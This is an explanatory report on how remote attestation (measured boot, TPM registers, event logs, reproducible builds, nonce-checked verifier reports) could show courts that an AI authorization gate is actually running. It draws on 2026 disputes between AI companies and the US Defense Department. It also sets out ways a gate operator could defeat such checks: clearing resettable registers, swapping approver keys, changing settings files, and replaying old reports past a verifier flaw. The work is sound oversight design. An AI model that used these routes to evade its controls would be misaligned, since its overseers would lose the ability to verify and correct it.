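# Remote attestation as evidence to courts and legislatures that an AI authorization gate is in force

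## What courts and legislatures are told about AI safeguards today

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party a signed report of the software it has loaded, and that party checks the report against what it expected. Customers who rent computing power use it to check remote machines. Courts and legislatures could in principle use it to check a government's computers. A government that runs a powerful AI system may promise that the system will act on grave commands only after several named people have approved them. Courts and legislatures have to hold the government to that promise, but at present they mostly rely on assurances from the government or the company that sold it the system.

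In a hypothetical country, the interior ministry uses an AI system to search police records, draft orders and send them to detention centres. By law, the system may issue a mass-detention order only when two of three officials have signed it: the minister, the national police chief and the ministry's chief legal officer. An authorization gate sits between the AI and the channel that carries orders to the detention centres. The gate is software that blocks a high-consequence AI action until the required people have approved it. It checks that the proposed order has enough genuine signatures, then releases or blocks it. When people carried out every step of such an order, a clerk or a police commander could refuse, so more depends on the gate as the AI takes over those steps.

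In the invented country, a constitutional court hears the detainees' complaints and a parliamentary committee supervises the ministry. Both want to know whether the gate works, but neither has anyone in the server room. This report calls them overseers, meaning courts, legislatures or bodies working for them that are outside the agency running the AI.

If a court asks whether the gate was in force when an order went out on the night of 3 May, the answer is yes only if the approved build, meaning the exact version the overseers accepted, was running at that time on the machine that sent the order. A copy altered to require one signature instead of two is not the approved build. Running the approved build on a demonstration server does not show that it runs on the server that sends the orders, and a gate that ran for inspectors on Monday may have been off on Tuesday night. A ministry spokesman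 could say in good faith that "we have installed the approved gate" and still be wrong, for the court's purposes, about the version, the machine or the time.

Today a court would receive a statement. In American litigation this is usually a written declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, while legislatures get testimony and written answers. Judges and committees can test these accounts with tools such as cross-examination, demands for documents and appointed experts, but these work best when someone outside the agency already has a reason to doubt the account and knows what to ask for. Two American disputes from 2026 show what evidence overseers have had so far about modern AI models.

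### OpenAI and "independently verify"

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes in detail how the company expects to hold a government customer to limits. OpenAI published it on 28 February and extended it on 2 March. The agreement, with what is now the US Department of Defense's name for itself, covers classified systems. OpenAI listed three "red lines": no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions like those of a "social credit" system.

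OpenAI argues that the red lines will hold because of how it delivers the product. The Department can use the models only through the cloud and receives no copies to load on devices in the field. OpenAI runs the surrounding safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests or answers. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. The company wrote that this arrangement lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

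OpenAI's cleared staff can review what the classifiers flag independently of the Department, and the Department knows what its own people do. A judge, a congressional committee or a citizen who suspects that the system has tracked her cannot repeat the check. OpenAI named no court, inspector or outside auditor with access to the results, and the working group it described consists of AI companies, cloud providers and Department officials. A committee could summon OpenAI's executives, but their testimony would only give it a second statement from the company to compare with the first.

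That second statement would still have some value as evidence. OpenAI is separate from the Department, has a reputation to lose, and says it can see, at a technical level, how the Department uses the models. But it also has a contract to keep and an interest in the public believing that the limits work. In its own list of questions and answers, OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and that it did not expect to need to.

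One clause in the contract language that OpenAI published comes close to an authorization gate. The Department may not use the system to take over high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law, regulation or Department policy. The duty to have a human approve therefore comes from those other rules. OpenAI says the contract fixes them as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limit. But OpenAI described no mechanism that stops an action until the approval arrives. The wording of 2 March also bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. Software cannot establish an intention, but it can much more easily record whether two valid signatures were present when an order left the building.

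The three parts of "in force" also look different here than in the invented ministry. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and expects to update it, which is sensible because people who want to evade a classifier learn how it behaves. But it also means no overseer holds an accepted version to compare with the one running on a given day.

### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) describes the limits that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed on the Department's use of Claude Gov. The Department used this version of Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but this was "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce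 it technologically and had no direct view of what the Department did with the model. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene.

The Department had already given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it had joined in authorizing Claude for sensitive unclassified work on government clouds. Such checks cover a company and a product at the time of the examination, so they do not establish what is running a year later.

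In late 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, kept those two, and on 26 February 2026 refused the final demand. On 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally determined that the company was a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Department had relied on two statutes.

Much of the early argument was about whether Anthropic could alter or shut off a model that the Pentagon was already running. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's report that quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the memorandum behind the designation that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights" (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). He doubted that the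 company could be relied on to keep its software working. Anthropic answered in a filing to the appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company had no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. The company added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

Judge Lin wrote that the government had then "backed away from the thrust of" its risk assessment, and that Anthropic "undisputedly" lacked any back-door access. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also reports that the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

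The judge settled that question by recording as undisputed a statement that one side had made and the other had stopped contesting. Courts do this every day because they have no reason to test what nobody disputes. The method depends on an opponent who knows enough to object and wants to. In the invented ministry's case, the ministry would say that the gate was running, and the company that built it very likely would too. The detainees might doubt this, but they would not know enough about the server to challenge either account. The parties also correct their own record. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the government wrote to the appeals court on 12 May, a week before oral argument, to update statements in its brief and in a declaration, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

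In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding the designation unlawful and retaliatory. But in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reached this result without relying on a back door. He cited the restrictions that Anthropic admits it trains into Claude, occasions when those restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. That dispute, he wrote, had left the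 Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

The majority answered the argument that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. It also read the statutory test as one that "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

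The two courts gave apparently conflicting accounts of Anthropic's powers. According to Judge Lin, the limits on the Department were only contractual, and Anthropic was "incapable" of enforcing them by technical means. Judge Katsas found the company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both accounts can be true if the first refers to the model already in service, which Anthropic could not alter, and the second to the next model, which it would train. The refusals raise a similar question about which software was running. Judge Lin described a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in which Claude had refused some prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

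A signed record of the software on the Department's machines would have helped with some of this. It could have shown which version refused a request and whether anyone had altered the deployed model from one day to the next, which is close to what the government first alleged. It would not have addressed the worry on which the majority decided the case, because a record of today's software is little evidence about a version that does not exist yet. Nor would it have resolved the doubt that both judges in the majority raised at the May argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas called it unpredictable. Knowing which model is running does not explain how it works. An authorization gate suits this kind of record better because it can be a short, conventional program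 that examiners read line by line. Once they have read it, knowing that this program and no other is running lets them predict much of what will happen.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant "manipulate" to cover intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product and enforces them honestly fell outside that meaning. She also warned that the next contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. At argument, she had told the lawyers that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

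On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 18 November, when the government urged the court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling therefore stands for now, and it affects who should install a gate. If a supplier that makes its product decline certain tasks can be a security risk whatever its motive, then a gate that a company imposes on an unwilling American agency has a weak legal basis. A gate that Congress or a court requires should have a stronger one, though no court has yet had to decide that.

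### When the agency does not know its own system

Relying on statements can cause problems even when no one acts in bad faith, and it did so before today's AI systems. In 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only from the government, approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American telephone records. The court attached a condition that resembles a gate, allowing analysts to search the records only with telephone numbers for which the agency had a reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to terrorism.

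In January 2009 the Justice Department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the National Security Agency had been automatically comparing incoming phone records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the court's standard of reasonable suspicion. In an order of 2 March 2009, declassified in 2013, Judge Reggie Walton found that the agency had repeatedly given the court inaccurate descriptions of the program. He required the government to seek the court's approval for searches case by case. The agency's director explained to the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

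In August 2013, Walton, by then the court's presiding judge, told the *Washington Post* in a written statement that the court has to rely on the accuracy of what the government tells it and lacks the capacity to investigate noncompliance itself. He added that other courts are in the same position when they enforce their orders against the government.

The court was about as demanding an overseer as a secret program is likely to have, with a written rule, regular reports and a judge who was prepared to be angry. Yet for more than two years the reports described a system that differed from the one in use. A declaration conveys what its author believes, and the author is often a senior official who learned it from a subordinate, who learned it from an engineer. Courts elsewhere have trusted computer systems on similar terms, most notoriously in the British Post Office's Horizon prosecutions.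 A record made by the machine itself would at least avoid the chain of people. Walton could have learned from such a record that the system was running software nobody had shown the court, but not that the alert process broke his rule, unless somebody had first read and understood the software.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Such a record would consist of three pieces of mathematics that engineers have used for decades.

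A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A program can compute one from a file of any length, and the widely used method called SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which a computer stores with exactly one bit different, begins 185f8db3. The same file gives the same hash on every computer, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. The invented ministry's overseers could therefore examine the gate program once, record its hash, and later recognize that exact program anywhere. A copy with an altered number of required signatures would have a different hash.

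A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. The public key can undo what the private key does. In a toy version, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and only remainders after division by 33 count. Starting with 2, the owner multiplies seven 2s together to get 128 and keeps the remainder, 29. Anyone with the public key can multiply three 29s together to get 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2 again. The toy version offers no protection, because anyone can see that 33 is 3 times 11 and work out the private key from that. Real keys of this type replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, and nobody has a practical method for finding its factors.

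A digital signature combines the hash and the key pair. Suppose the invented police chief wants to approve a detention order whose hash, in toy form, is 4. She multiplies seven 4s together, gets 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is her signature, which she sends with the order. The gate computes the hash of the order it received, which is 4. It then multiplies three 16s together, gets 4,096, and divides by 33, which also leaves a remainder of 4. The two match, so the holder of the private key signed this text. If someone has since added names to the order, its hash might be 5. The signature still gives 4, so the gate refuses the order.

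The signature does not establish that the police chief read the order, or that nobody had borrowed her key. Code signing, in which the company that built the gate signs the program, has a similar limit. It lets a court tell that the company approved the file, but not whether the ministry's server is running it.

A machine can also hold a private key. If the manufacturer seals one inside the hardware, and the machine hashes each piece of software as it starts, the machine can sign those hashes and send them to the constitutional court. The court could check the signature with the public key and compare the hashes with those of the approved build, without asking anyone at the ministry or the company what is running. But a chip, unlike a witness, can't be cross-examined or imprisoned for perjury. Could a signed report from the machine still replace the sworn statement?

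## How a machine records the software it starts

A machine's report could replace a sworn statement only if the machine had an accurate record of what it had loaded. Code signing, secure boot and measured boot have confusingly similar purposes, but only measured boot produces such a record. If the invented ministry truthfully told the constitutional court that the vendor had signed the gate and that the server used secure boot, the court would still not know which program was releasing detention orders.

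### What each technique would tell the court

The company that builds the gate signs the code to record its approval. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists ways this can fail, including theft of the signing key and the signing of malicious code. The invented ministry's gate could have a more ordinary problem. Suppose the company once built a test version that accepts a single signature, so that its engineers could try the system without involving three officials, and signed that version too. The company's signature on it stays valid, as does its signature on last year's version, which has a bug the company has since fixed. A signature check would accept either version as well as the approved build.

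Secure boot works on the server and can block programs during start-up. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes two lists that the server checks before it runs a program. The server blocks a program that matches the deny list, runs one that matches the allow list, and blocks one that matches neither.

Secure boot protects the ministry against intruders, but it does much less for a court that wants to check on the ministry, because the ministry owns the server and a machine's owner can change both lists. The checks also usually end with the operating system, while the gate is an application that starts later. Secure boot works locally and, according to the NSA, has no mechanism of its own to attest its state to an outside party. Even the machine's own display can be wrong. Computers infected with the BlackLotus malware still indicated that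 secure boot was active and enforcing when it no longer was.

In measured boot, each program in the start-up sequence records the hash of the next one and then runs it, whether or not anyone has approved it. *Boot Guard*, from the documentation of Slim Bootloader, a start-up program for Intel machines, says that measured boot does not halt on an error because the checking happens after the whole system has started. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, writes the standard for the security chip that keeps the record. Its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) states the philosophy that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately.

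If the invented ministry installed the test version, a server with measured boot would still start normally and release orders on one signature. But its record would contain the wrong hash. Measured boot would therefore let a court that obtained the record check the ministry's claim about the gate, but it would not protect anyone from the order.

A machine can use secure boot and measured boot together, and its security chip can then record the secure boot lists too. But the NSA warns administrators not to assume that secure boot is on just because a machine has a security chip or uses attestation, so an overseer has to ask about secure boot and measured boot separately.

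### From power-on to the gate

A chain of measurements has to begin with code that nobody can easily change. When the invented ministry's server powers on, the processor runs a small program stored in read-only memory. This program hashes the firmware, the built-in software that gets the disks, network and other hardware working, and sends the hash to the security chip before running the firmware. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, a small program that finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the gate program before starting it.

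*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses a similar chain as its example and stresses that each stage must measure the next before starting it. Otherwise a tampered program could supply a false hash for itself. The security chip would not detect this, because it stores the values that software sends it without checking them.

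A tampered operating system could send the chip the hash of the approved gate and then run another program, but the boot loader would already have sent the chip the hash of the tampered operating system. To hide that, the attacker would have to tamper with the boot loader, which the firmware has measured, and then with the firmware, which the first code to run has measured. Nothing on the machine measures that first code. Birkholz and colleagues say that claims about this layer typically come from an endorser, such as the manufacturer. The court therefore still relies on somebody's word, but it is a chip or computer maker's word about a part it sells to thousands of customers, rather than the ministry's word about its own server.

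TCG (2023) specifies in detail what the firmware of an ordinary PC measures, but it does not cover the final step, from the operating system to the gate. The people who build the gate have to make sure that the operating system measures their program too. Otherwise, a server could have a working security chip and a complete record of its firmware but no record of the gate.

### The register rule

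The chip keeps the record in registers, which are small stores that each hold one hash. A register usually starts at zero when the machine starts. From then on, software can add to it only by a rule that both TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used firmware project, and Microsoft's *TPM Replay* give as a formula:

new register = hash(old register followed by hash of the component)

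The chip hashes the register's old value together with each new entry, so one register can cover any number of programs without growing. The result also depends on the order of the entries.

This toy example uses two-digit hashes. To hash two numbers, the toy chip writes them side by side, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The hashes of the four programs on the invented ministry's server are made up. The last two rows are alternatives because the server loads either the approved gate or a copy in which someone has changed one line so that it requires one signature instead of two.

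| Program | Its hash | Old register followed by hash | New register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 17 | 4117 | 43 |
| Operating system | 62 | 4362 | 94 |
| Gate, approved build | 35 | 9435 | 26 |
| Gate, one line changed | 88 | 9488 | 79 |

The court's reference value for the whole chain is 26, but a server with the altered gate ends at 79. A change in the firmware would also change the value in every later row, and loading the operating system before the boot loader would give 5.

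Suppose the ministry has run the altered gate and wants the register to show 26 before anyone looks. It can't write 26 directly because, according to TCG, software can change a register only by adding to it under this rule or by resetting it. The ministry could try adding one more entry that brings the register back to 26. In the toy version this is easy, because an entry of 80 gives 7980, which leaves a remainder of 26. With a real hash such as SHA-256, finding such an entry is not practical.

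That leaves resetting. TCG says that it should not be possible to reset the chip without also resetting the code that begins the measurements. In practice, the ministry has to restart the server, which then measures everything again from power-on. If it loads the altered gate again, the register will show 79 again. (A person with tools and access to the inside of the machine may be able to separate the two resets, which is a question of custody.)

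Some registers are less protected than others. According to the *tpm2_pcrreset* manual page in tpm2-tools, software cannot reset registers 0 to 15, but an ordinary command from the operating system can clear register 23 and, on some chips, register 16. Microsoft lists registers 16 to 23 as being for debugging, applications and a special kind of late start. A builder could reasonably treat the gate as an application and put its measurement in register 23. An administrator could then run an altered gate, clear the register and add the approved gate's hash. An overseer should insist on a register that only a restart can clear.

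A restart also erases an accurate record. If the invented ministry restarted its server on 4 May, the registers would contain nothing about the night of 3 May. For the court to use the values from that night, someone must have collected them in a fresh, signed report before the restart.

### Reading the record

A wrong register value doesn't show what changed. A court that saw 79 instead of 26 would not know whether someone had altered the gate or the ministry had installed a routine firmware update. So the machine also keeps an event log, which lists the individual measurements in order. Real logs are long. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* gives an example with 136 entries that went into registers during one start-up of a computer running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system.

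The event log sits in ordinary files and memory, where an administrator can edit it. The Linux kernel documentation page *TPM Event Log* therefore treats it as untrusted until it has been checked against the registers. The checker starts from zero, applies the register rule to each entry and compares the result with the register. In the toy example, the log from the altered server lists 41, 17, 62 and 88, which gives 79, and the court can see that only the gate differs. If the ministry replaced the 88 with 35, the replay would give 26 while the chip still held 79. Intel's attestation service returns an error for a mismatch like this. Once the log has passed the check, the checker can judge entries individually instead of requiring an exact final value, so a routine update elsewhere on the machine need not make it fail attestation.

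This works only if the log is complete, and machines that nobody has tampered with sometimes produce faulty logs. In *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*, the blogger mjg59 describes a computer on which replaying the log did not produce the value in the register that tracks the secure boot settings. He writes that a checker then has no idea what the machine's security state is. A court could not treat such a mismatch as proof of tampering or as a pass. The reasonable result is "unknown", and the ministry would have to go back to giving explanations.

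An overseer also has to check the hashes, not just the labels next to them. The documentation of systemd, the software that manages start-up on many Linux machines, lists both the log description of each measurement and the data that the hash covers, and these often differ. When they do, someone could relabel a log entry "approved gate" and the replay would still match the register, because the label was not part of the hashed data.

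### Measuring one program instead of a whole machine

Checking 136 entries every time a machine starts is hard work, and it has to continue indefinitely because updates change the measurements. Liam Wisehart, who writes about securing large fleets of servers, calls measuring every step of the boot process across an organization "a tremendous undertaking" (Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*). A parliamentary committee with two technical advisers could not keep doing this work for a ministry.

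Protected environments reduce the work by measuring only the gate and whatever its builders packaged with it. The processor sets aside part of memory for the gate, hashes the program as it loads, and then prevents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing that memory. The invented ministry could then update its operating system every week without changing the gate's measurement, and an administrator who controlled the operating system could not rewrite the running gate. The overseer has to trust the processor's maker and the processor's internal software, which sometimes needs security fixes. Some products isolate a whole virtual computer instead of one program, which makes an operating system part of the measurement again.

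Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends something close to an authorization gate for AI that runs on a customer's own equipment. The company writes that "Model output should recommend actions, not authorize them" and leaves the decision to a conventional program that runs outside the model and that the customer protects and attests. It adds that irreversible or high-consequence actions also need independent approval or another safeguard, because such a program limits what a model can do but does not ensure that every permitted action is safe.

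The protection covers the gate's memory, but the operating system outside still starts the gate and carries messages to and from it. The ministry could start the gate correctly, attest it, and never send it an order. A measurement of the gate does not show whether the detention centres would accept an order that came by another route.

### Where the reference value comes from

The explanation so far has assumed that the court has a correct hash to compare with. To get one, somebody has to show that the file the server runs was made from source code that people have read. Source code is the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler turns it into machine code, and the hash in the register is a hash of the machine code. An expert who has read every line of the gate's source code, and found the rule that two of three officials must sign, still doesn't know whether the file on the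 ministry's server was compiled from that code.

A reproducible build closes this gap. *Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, which promotes the practice, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. In the invented country, the court's expert would read the source code, run the compiler with the published settings and hash the result, getting 35 in the toy example. The parliamentary committee's adviser and an expert for the detainees can do the same on their own computers and should also get 35. None of them has to trust the company's build or each other. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* notes that several independent parties can agree on a correct result in this way. The three experts should not all use the same copy of the compiler, however,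 since a tampered copy would give them all the same tampered gate.

Identical copies can be hard to produce. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) lists the usual causes of differences, such as the name of the folder in which someone compiled the program, file permissions, language settings and the order in which parallel tasks finished. Any one of these is enough to change the hash. But Russ Cox's team, which works on the programming language Go, removed ten such sources of variation, and since August 2023 Go's own tools have come out identical whichever computer builds them. Andrew Ayer has independently checked many of these builds.

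If a build is unreliable, a mismatch proves very little in court, because there is always a possible innocent explanation. If the expert gets 52 where the ministry's server shows 35, the ministry can answer that she used a different folder name, and it may be right. Before the overseers accept the gate, the company should therefore have to show that outsiders can repeat the build.

If the build can't be repeated, the overseers have two weaker options. Their own experts can compile the reviewed source once and give the finished file to the ministry to install, so that the reference value comes from those experts. This satisfies the court but leaves the detainees relying on the court's experts. Alternatively, the company can attest the machine that does the building, as Microsoft suggests, so that the checker verifies the build system's software as it would any other computer's. This still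 requires trust in the people who set up the build system and in the hardware under it.

The source code may be secret because the company claims trade secrets or the ministry says that publication would help people evade the system. A court could let one expert read and build the code under a confidentiality order, and everyone else would then rely on that expert. If no outsider may read it, a hash can still show that the server runs the same program that inspectors tested in January. The inspectors could have sent that program sample orders with one signature and watched it block them, but they could not have found a hidden exception that applies only on certain dates or to orders with a certain reference number. If the program had such an exception in January, a matching hash would prove that the exception was still there.

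### What the hash leaves out

A measurement covers only the data that someone chose to hash, as it was when they hashed it. Suppose the invented ministry's gate reads the public keys of the three approving officials from a separate file. This is a sensible and common design, because the company doesn't have to rebuild the program whenever an official is replaced. An administrator replaces the keys of the police chief and the chief legal officer with two new ones and gives both private keys to an aide of the minister. The gate program has not changed, so its hash is still 35 and the register still ends at 26. The aide signs a mass-detention order with both keys. The gate finds two valid signatures from its list of three and releases the order.

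The attestation would pass because the approved build was running on the right machine at the right time. But two of the three officials no longer had a say, and the third did not need to take part, so the gate provided no real control.

Changing other settings can do the same damage. The settings file, rather than the program, may contain the number of required signatures and the definition of a mass-detention order. If the gate applies to orders covering more than 50 people, someone could change the 50 to 5,000 and leave the signature check working. Attackers can even use a configuration file to take over a program. The NSA describes BootHole, a flaw in a common Linux boot loader that let attackers get past secure boot and run their own code at start-up, using only malformed configuration files.

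Designers can add all of this to the record, and some already record similar things. For example, systemd measures its boot menu's configuration file, the instructions passed to the core of the operating system, the machine's identity and, on each user's first login after a restart, that user's record. It also measures some hardware information that the firmware is supposed to measure, because its developers found that the firmware on many machines did not. An overseer can't rely on a standard to know what a particular server records, and has to check that server's event log.

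For the ministry's gate, the simplest remedy is to build the list of approvers, the required number and the definitions into the program, so that nobody can change them without changing the program's hash. Each new police chief would then require a new build and a new decision by the overseers, which may be tolerable for three officials but would not be for three hundred. Alternatively, the gate can hash the list and settings and add the result to a register before reading them. The open firmware project coreboot keeps data that changes in a separate register, according to its *Measured Boot* documentation, so that the expected values for the rest stay predictable. If the gate did the same, the court would see that the program was the approved one and that the list had changed since the last check. If the ministry changes the list while the gate is running, the gate has to add the new hash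 before it accepts a signature under the new list. The court would still need to know whose keys were on the list, because the hash shows only that the list is the agreed one, not who holds the private keys.

Files that the gate loads after start-up raise the same difficulty. Microsoft warns that an approved and properly measured system can still load a poisoned file. The gate might use an add-on module to read the ministry's order forms, for example. A replacement module could tell the gate that an order covers 12 people when it names 12,000, and the gate would let it through as a minor matter. The safest gate loads nothing after it starts. One that must load files should measure each of them first, and the overseers then need a reference value for each file. (The AI model's own weights are a very large file of this kind, but identifying a model is a different matter from checking the gate.)

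Changes in memory are harder to deal with. The register holds the hash of the program as the machine loaded it, so if an attacker later uses a flaw in the gate to alter its instructions while it runs, the register stays at 26. Wisehart writes that measured boot covers only start-up and leaves the running machine to other security tools, but that an attack of this kind should not survive a restart if the chain is set up properly. Regular restarts would therefore help, as long as the overseers collect a report before each restart clears the registers. The altered approver list would survive a restart because it is a file on disk.

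A protected environment keeps an administrator's software out of the gate's memory, but it does not protect against a flaw in the gate itself, which an attacker can exploit by sending the gate a malformed order. A short program that accepts few kinds of input gives such an attacker fewer opportunities. Microsoft also recommends treating trust in a machine as a lease that expires when fresh measurements no longer match the approved state. Frequent checks would shorten the time an altered list could go unnoticed, if the gate measures the list, but they would not detect a change in memory that no software measures.

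## How the record reaches an outside overseer

The registers and the event log are on the invented ministry's server. The constitutional court has no connection to that server, and nobody on its staff can read a register. Somebody outside the ministry has to request the record, check it and give the judges an answer they can use.

### Who does which job

Birkholz and colleagues, whose architecture document engineers usually cite by its number, RFC 9334, divide this work among several roles. The attester is the machine that reports on itself, which here is the server running the gate. The verifier checks the report. The relying party is whoever acts on the verifier's result, so the court or the parliamentary committee. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the chip measures and signs properly. A reference value provider supplies the hashes that a good report should contain, and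 in the invented country these would come from the experts who rebuilt the gate from its source code. (The document calls the machine's report "Evidence", but the word has nothing to do there with what a court would admit.)

RFC 9334 allows one organization to hold several roles, so the overseers have to decide who runs the verifier. If the ministry or the company that built the gate ran it, the signed result would amount to that party's own declaration. A technical office that reports to parliament, or a court-appointed expert, would be a better choice.

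The verifier also needs a written policy on matters such as whether a server with last month's firmware may pass. Whoever writes the policy decides what counts as a pass, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change it defeats the check. They also recommend keeping policies and reference values confidential where these would reveal a system's defences. A court would normally want both sides to see the test it applies, so it would have to decide how much of the policy the detainees' lawyers may read.

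### Two routes to the court

RFC 9334 describes two ways to connect these parties. In the passport model, the server sends its report to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to whoever asks, as a citizen gets a passport once and shows it at many borders. In the background-check model, the server sends its report to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result, as an employer might contact an applicant's former employers.

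Under the passport model, the invented ministry would hold its own results, so it could file a month-old pass with the court and withhold any failures. An expiry date on each result would limit the use of old passes but would not reveal failures. Under the background-check model, the court keeps a copy of the report, chooses the verifier and learns of failures too. If the ministry disputed the result, the court could send the same report to a second verifier. The ministry could still refuse to produce a report, but the judge would see the refusal and could ask about it.

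However, the court would then hold information that could help an attacker. A report may show, for instance, that a server runs firmware with a known weakness. The ministry could fairly argue for sealing the reports, and the detainees' expert might have to read them under a confidentiality order. One advantage of the passport model is that a verifier's result can leave such details out. The model also suits a relying party that needs an answer quickly and can't contact a verifier, such as a computer at a detention centre. The two models can be combined, since RFC 9334 lets a relying party run a background check and then give the result back to the machine to show to others.

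Either route fails if the verifier is unreachable. In RFC 9334, a relying party assumes the machine does not comply until it has an authentic, satisfactory result. A court could adopt the same default and record "no result" for a night without a check, instead of assuming the gate was on.

### One exchange, step by step

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out a workflow for checking the firmware and software on network equipment that contains a security chip. The ministry's server could go through much the same steps.

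Suppose the court orders a check and appoints an expert as the verifier. She generates a nonce, a random number that nobody at the ministry could have predicted, and sends it to the server. The chip signs the register values and the nonce together. In a toy version, the register holds 26 and the nonce is 58. The chip writes them side by side as 2658, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 18, as the hash of its report. Using the same toy key pair as in the police chief's signature, the chip turns 18 into a signature of 6. The expert turns the 6 back into 18, which matches the hash and shows that the report is genuine and was made in response to her nonce.

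On Tuesday the ministry runs the altered gate, and when the expert sends a new nonce, 71, the ministry returns Monday's report. She expects 31, the hash of 2671, but the old signature still gives 18. The nonce therefore lets her detect an old report presented as current. If she sent the nonce at 2:00:00 and the report arrived at 2:00:03, the chip signed it within those three seconds, though the register values in it may date from a start-up weeks earlier.

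This works only if the verifier compares the two numbers. Project Veraison, an open-source program that many engineers treat as a model for other verifiers, did not do so for security chips. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, sent it an old report in a new session, and it returned the passing grade, "affirming". Veraison had issued a fresh nonce and copied it into its own signed result, so anyone who read the result would have seen the right number, but it had never checked the nonce inside the report. Sokolov found the same omission in the source code of the project's other component for security chips, while all three components he audited for other hardware made the comparison. After a one-line change and a short added rule, Veraison gave the same replayed report the failing grade. Sokolov told the project in June 2026, and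 in July a maintainer approved a partial fix, which makes the report's nonce available for comparison but leaves out the rule that compares it.

The flaw was in reference code, and Sokolov does not report that anyone exploited it. A court should still have the verifier tested before relying on it. The expert could give it an old report, an altered report and a report from the wrong machine, and check that it rejects all three.

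The signature also stops the ministry from changing a 79 to a 26 on the way to the court. When Sokolov flipped one byte in a report, Veraison rejected the report and recorded that it could not verify the signature.

Next, the expert has to know whose key made the signature. The chip maker issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key matches a private key sealed in one of its chips. Another certificate may authenticate the key that signed the first, and she follows this chain until she reaches a public key of the manufacturer that she already holds. This check keeps a program from passing as a chip. In Sokolov's experiments, the "chip" was a program, and Veraison accepted its reports because Sokolov had registered its key as trusted. Sokolov states that the results carry no hardware guarantee. A court clerk who registered keys from a list supplied by the ministry,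 without checking certificates, could also trust an imitation.

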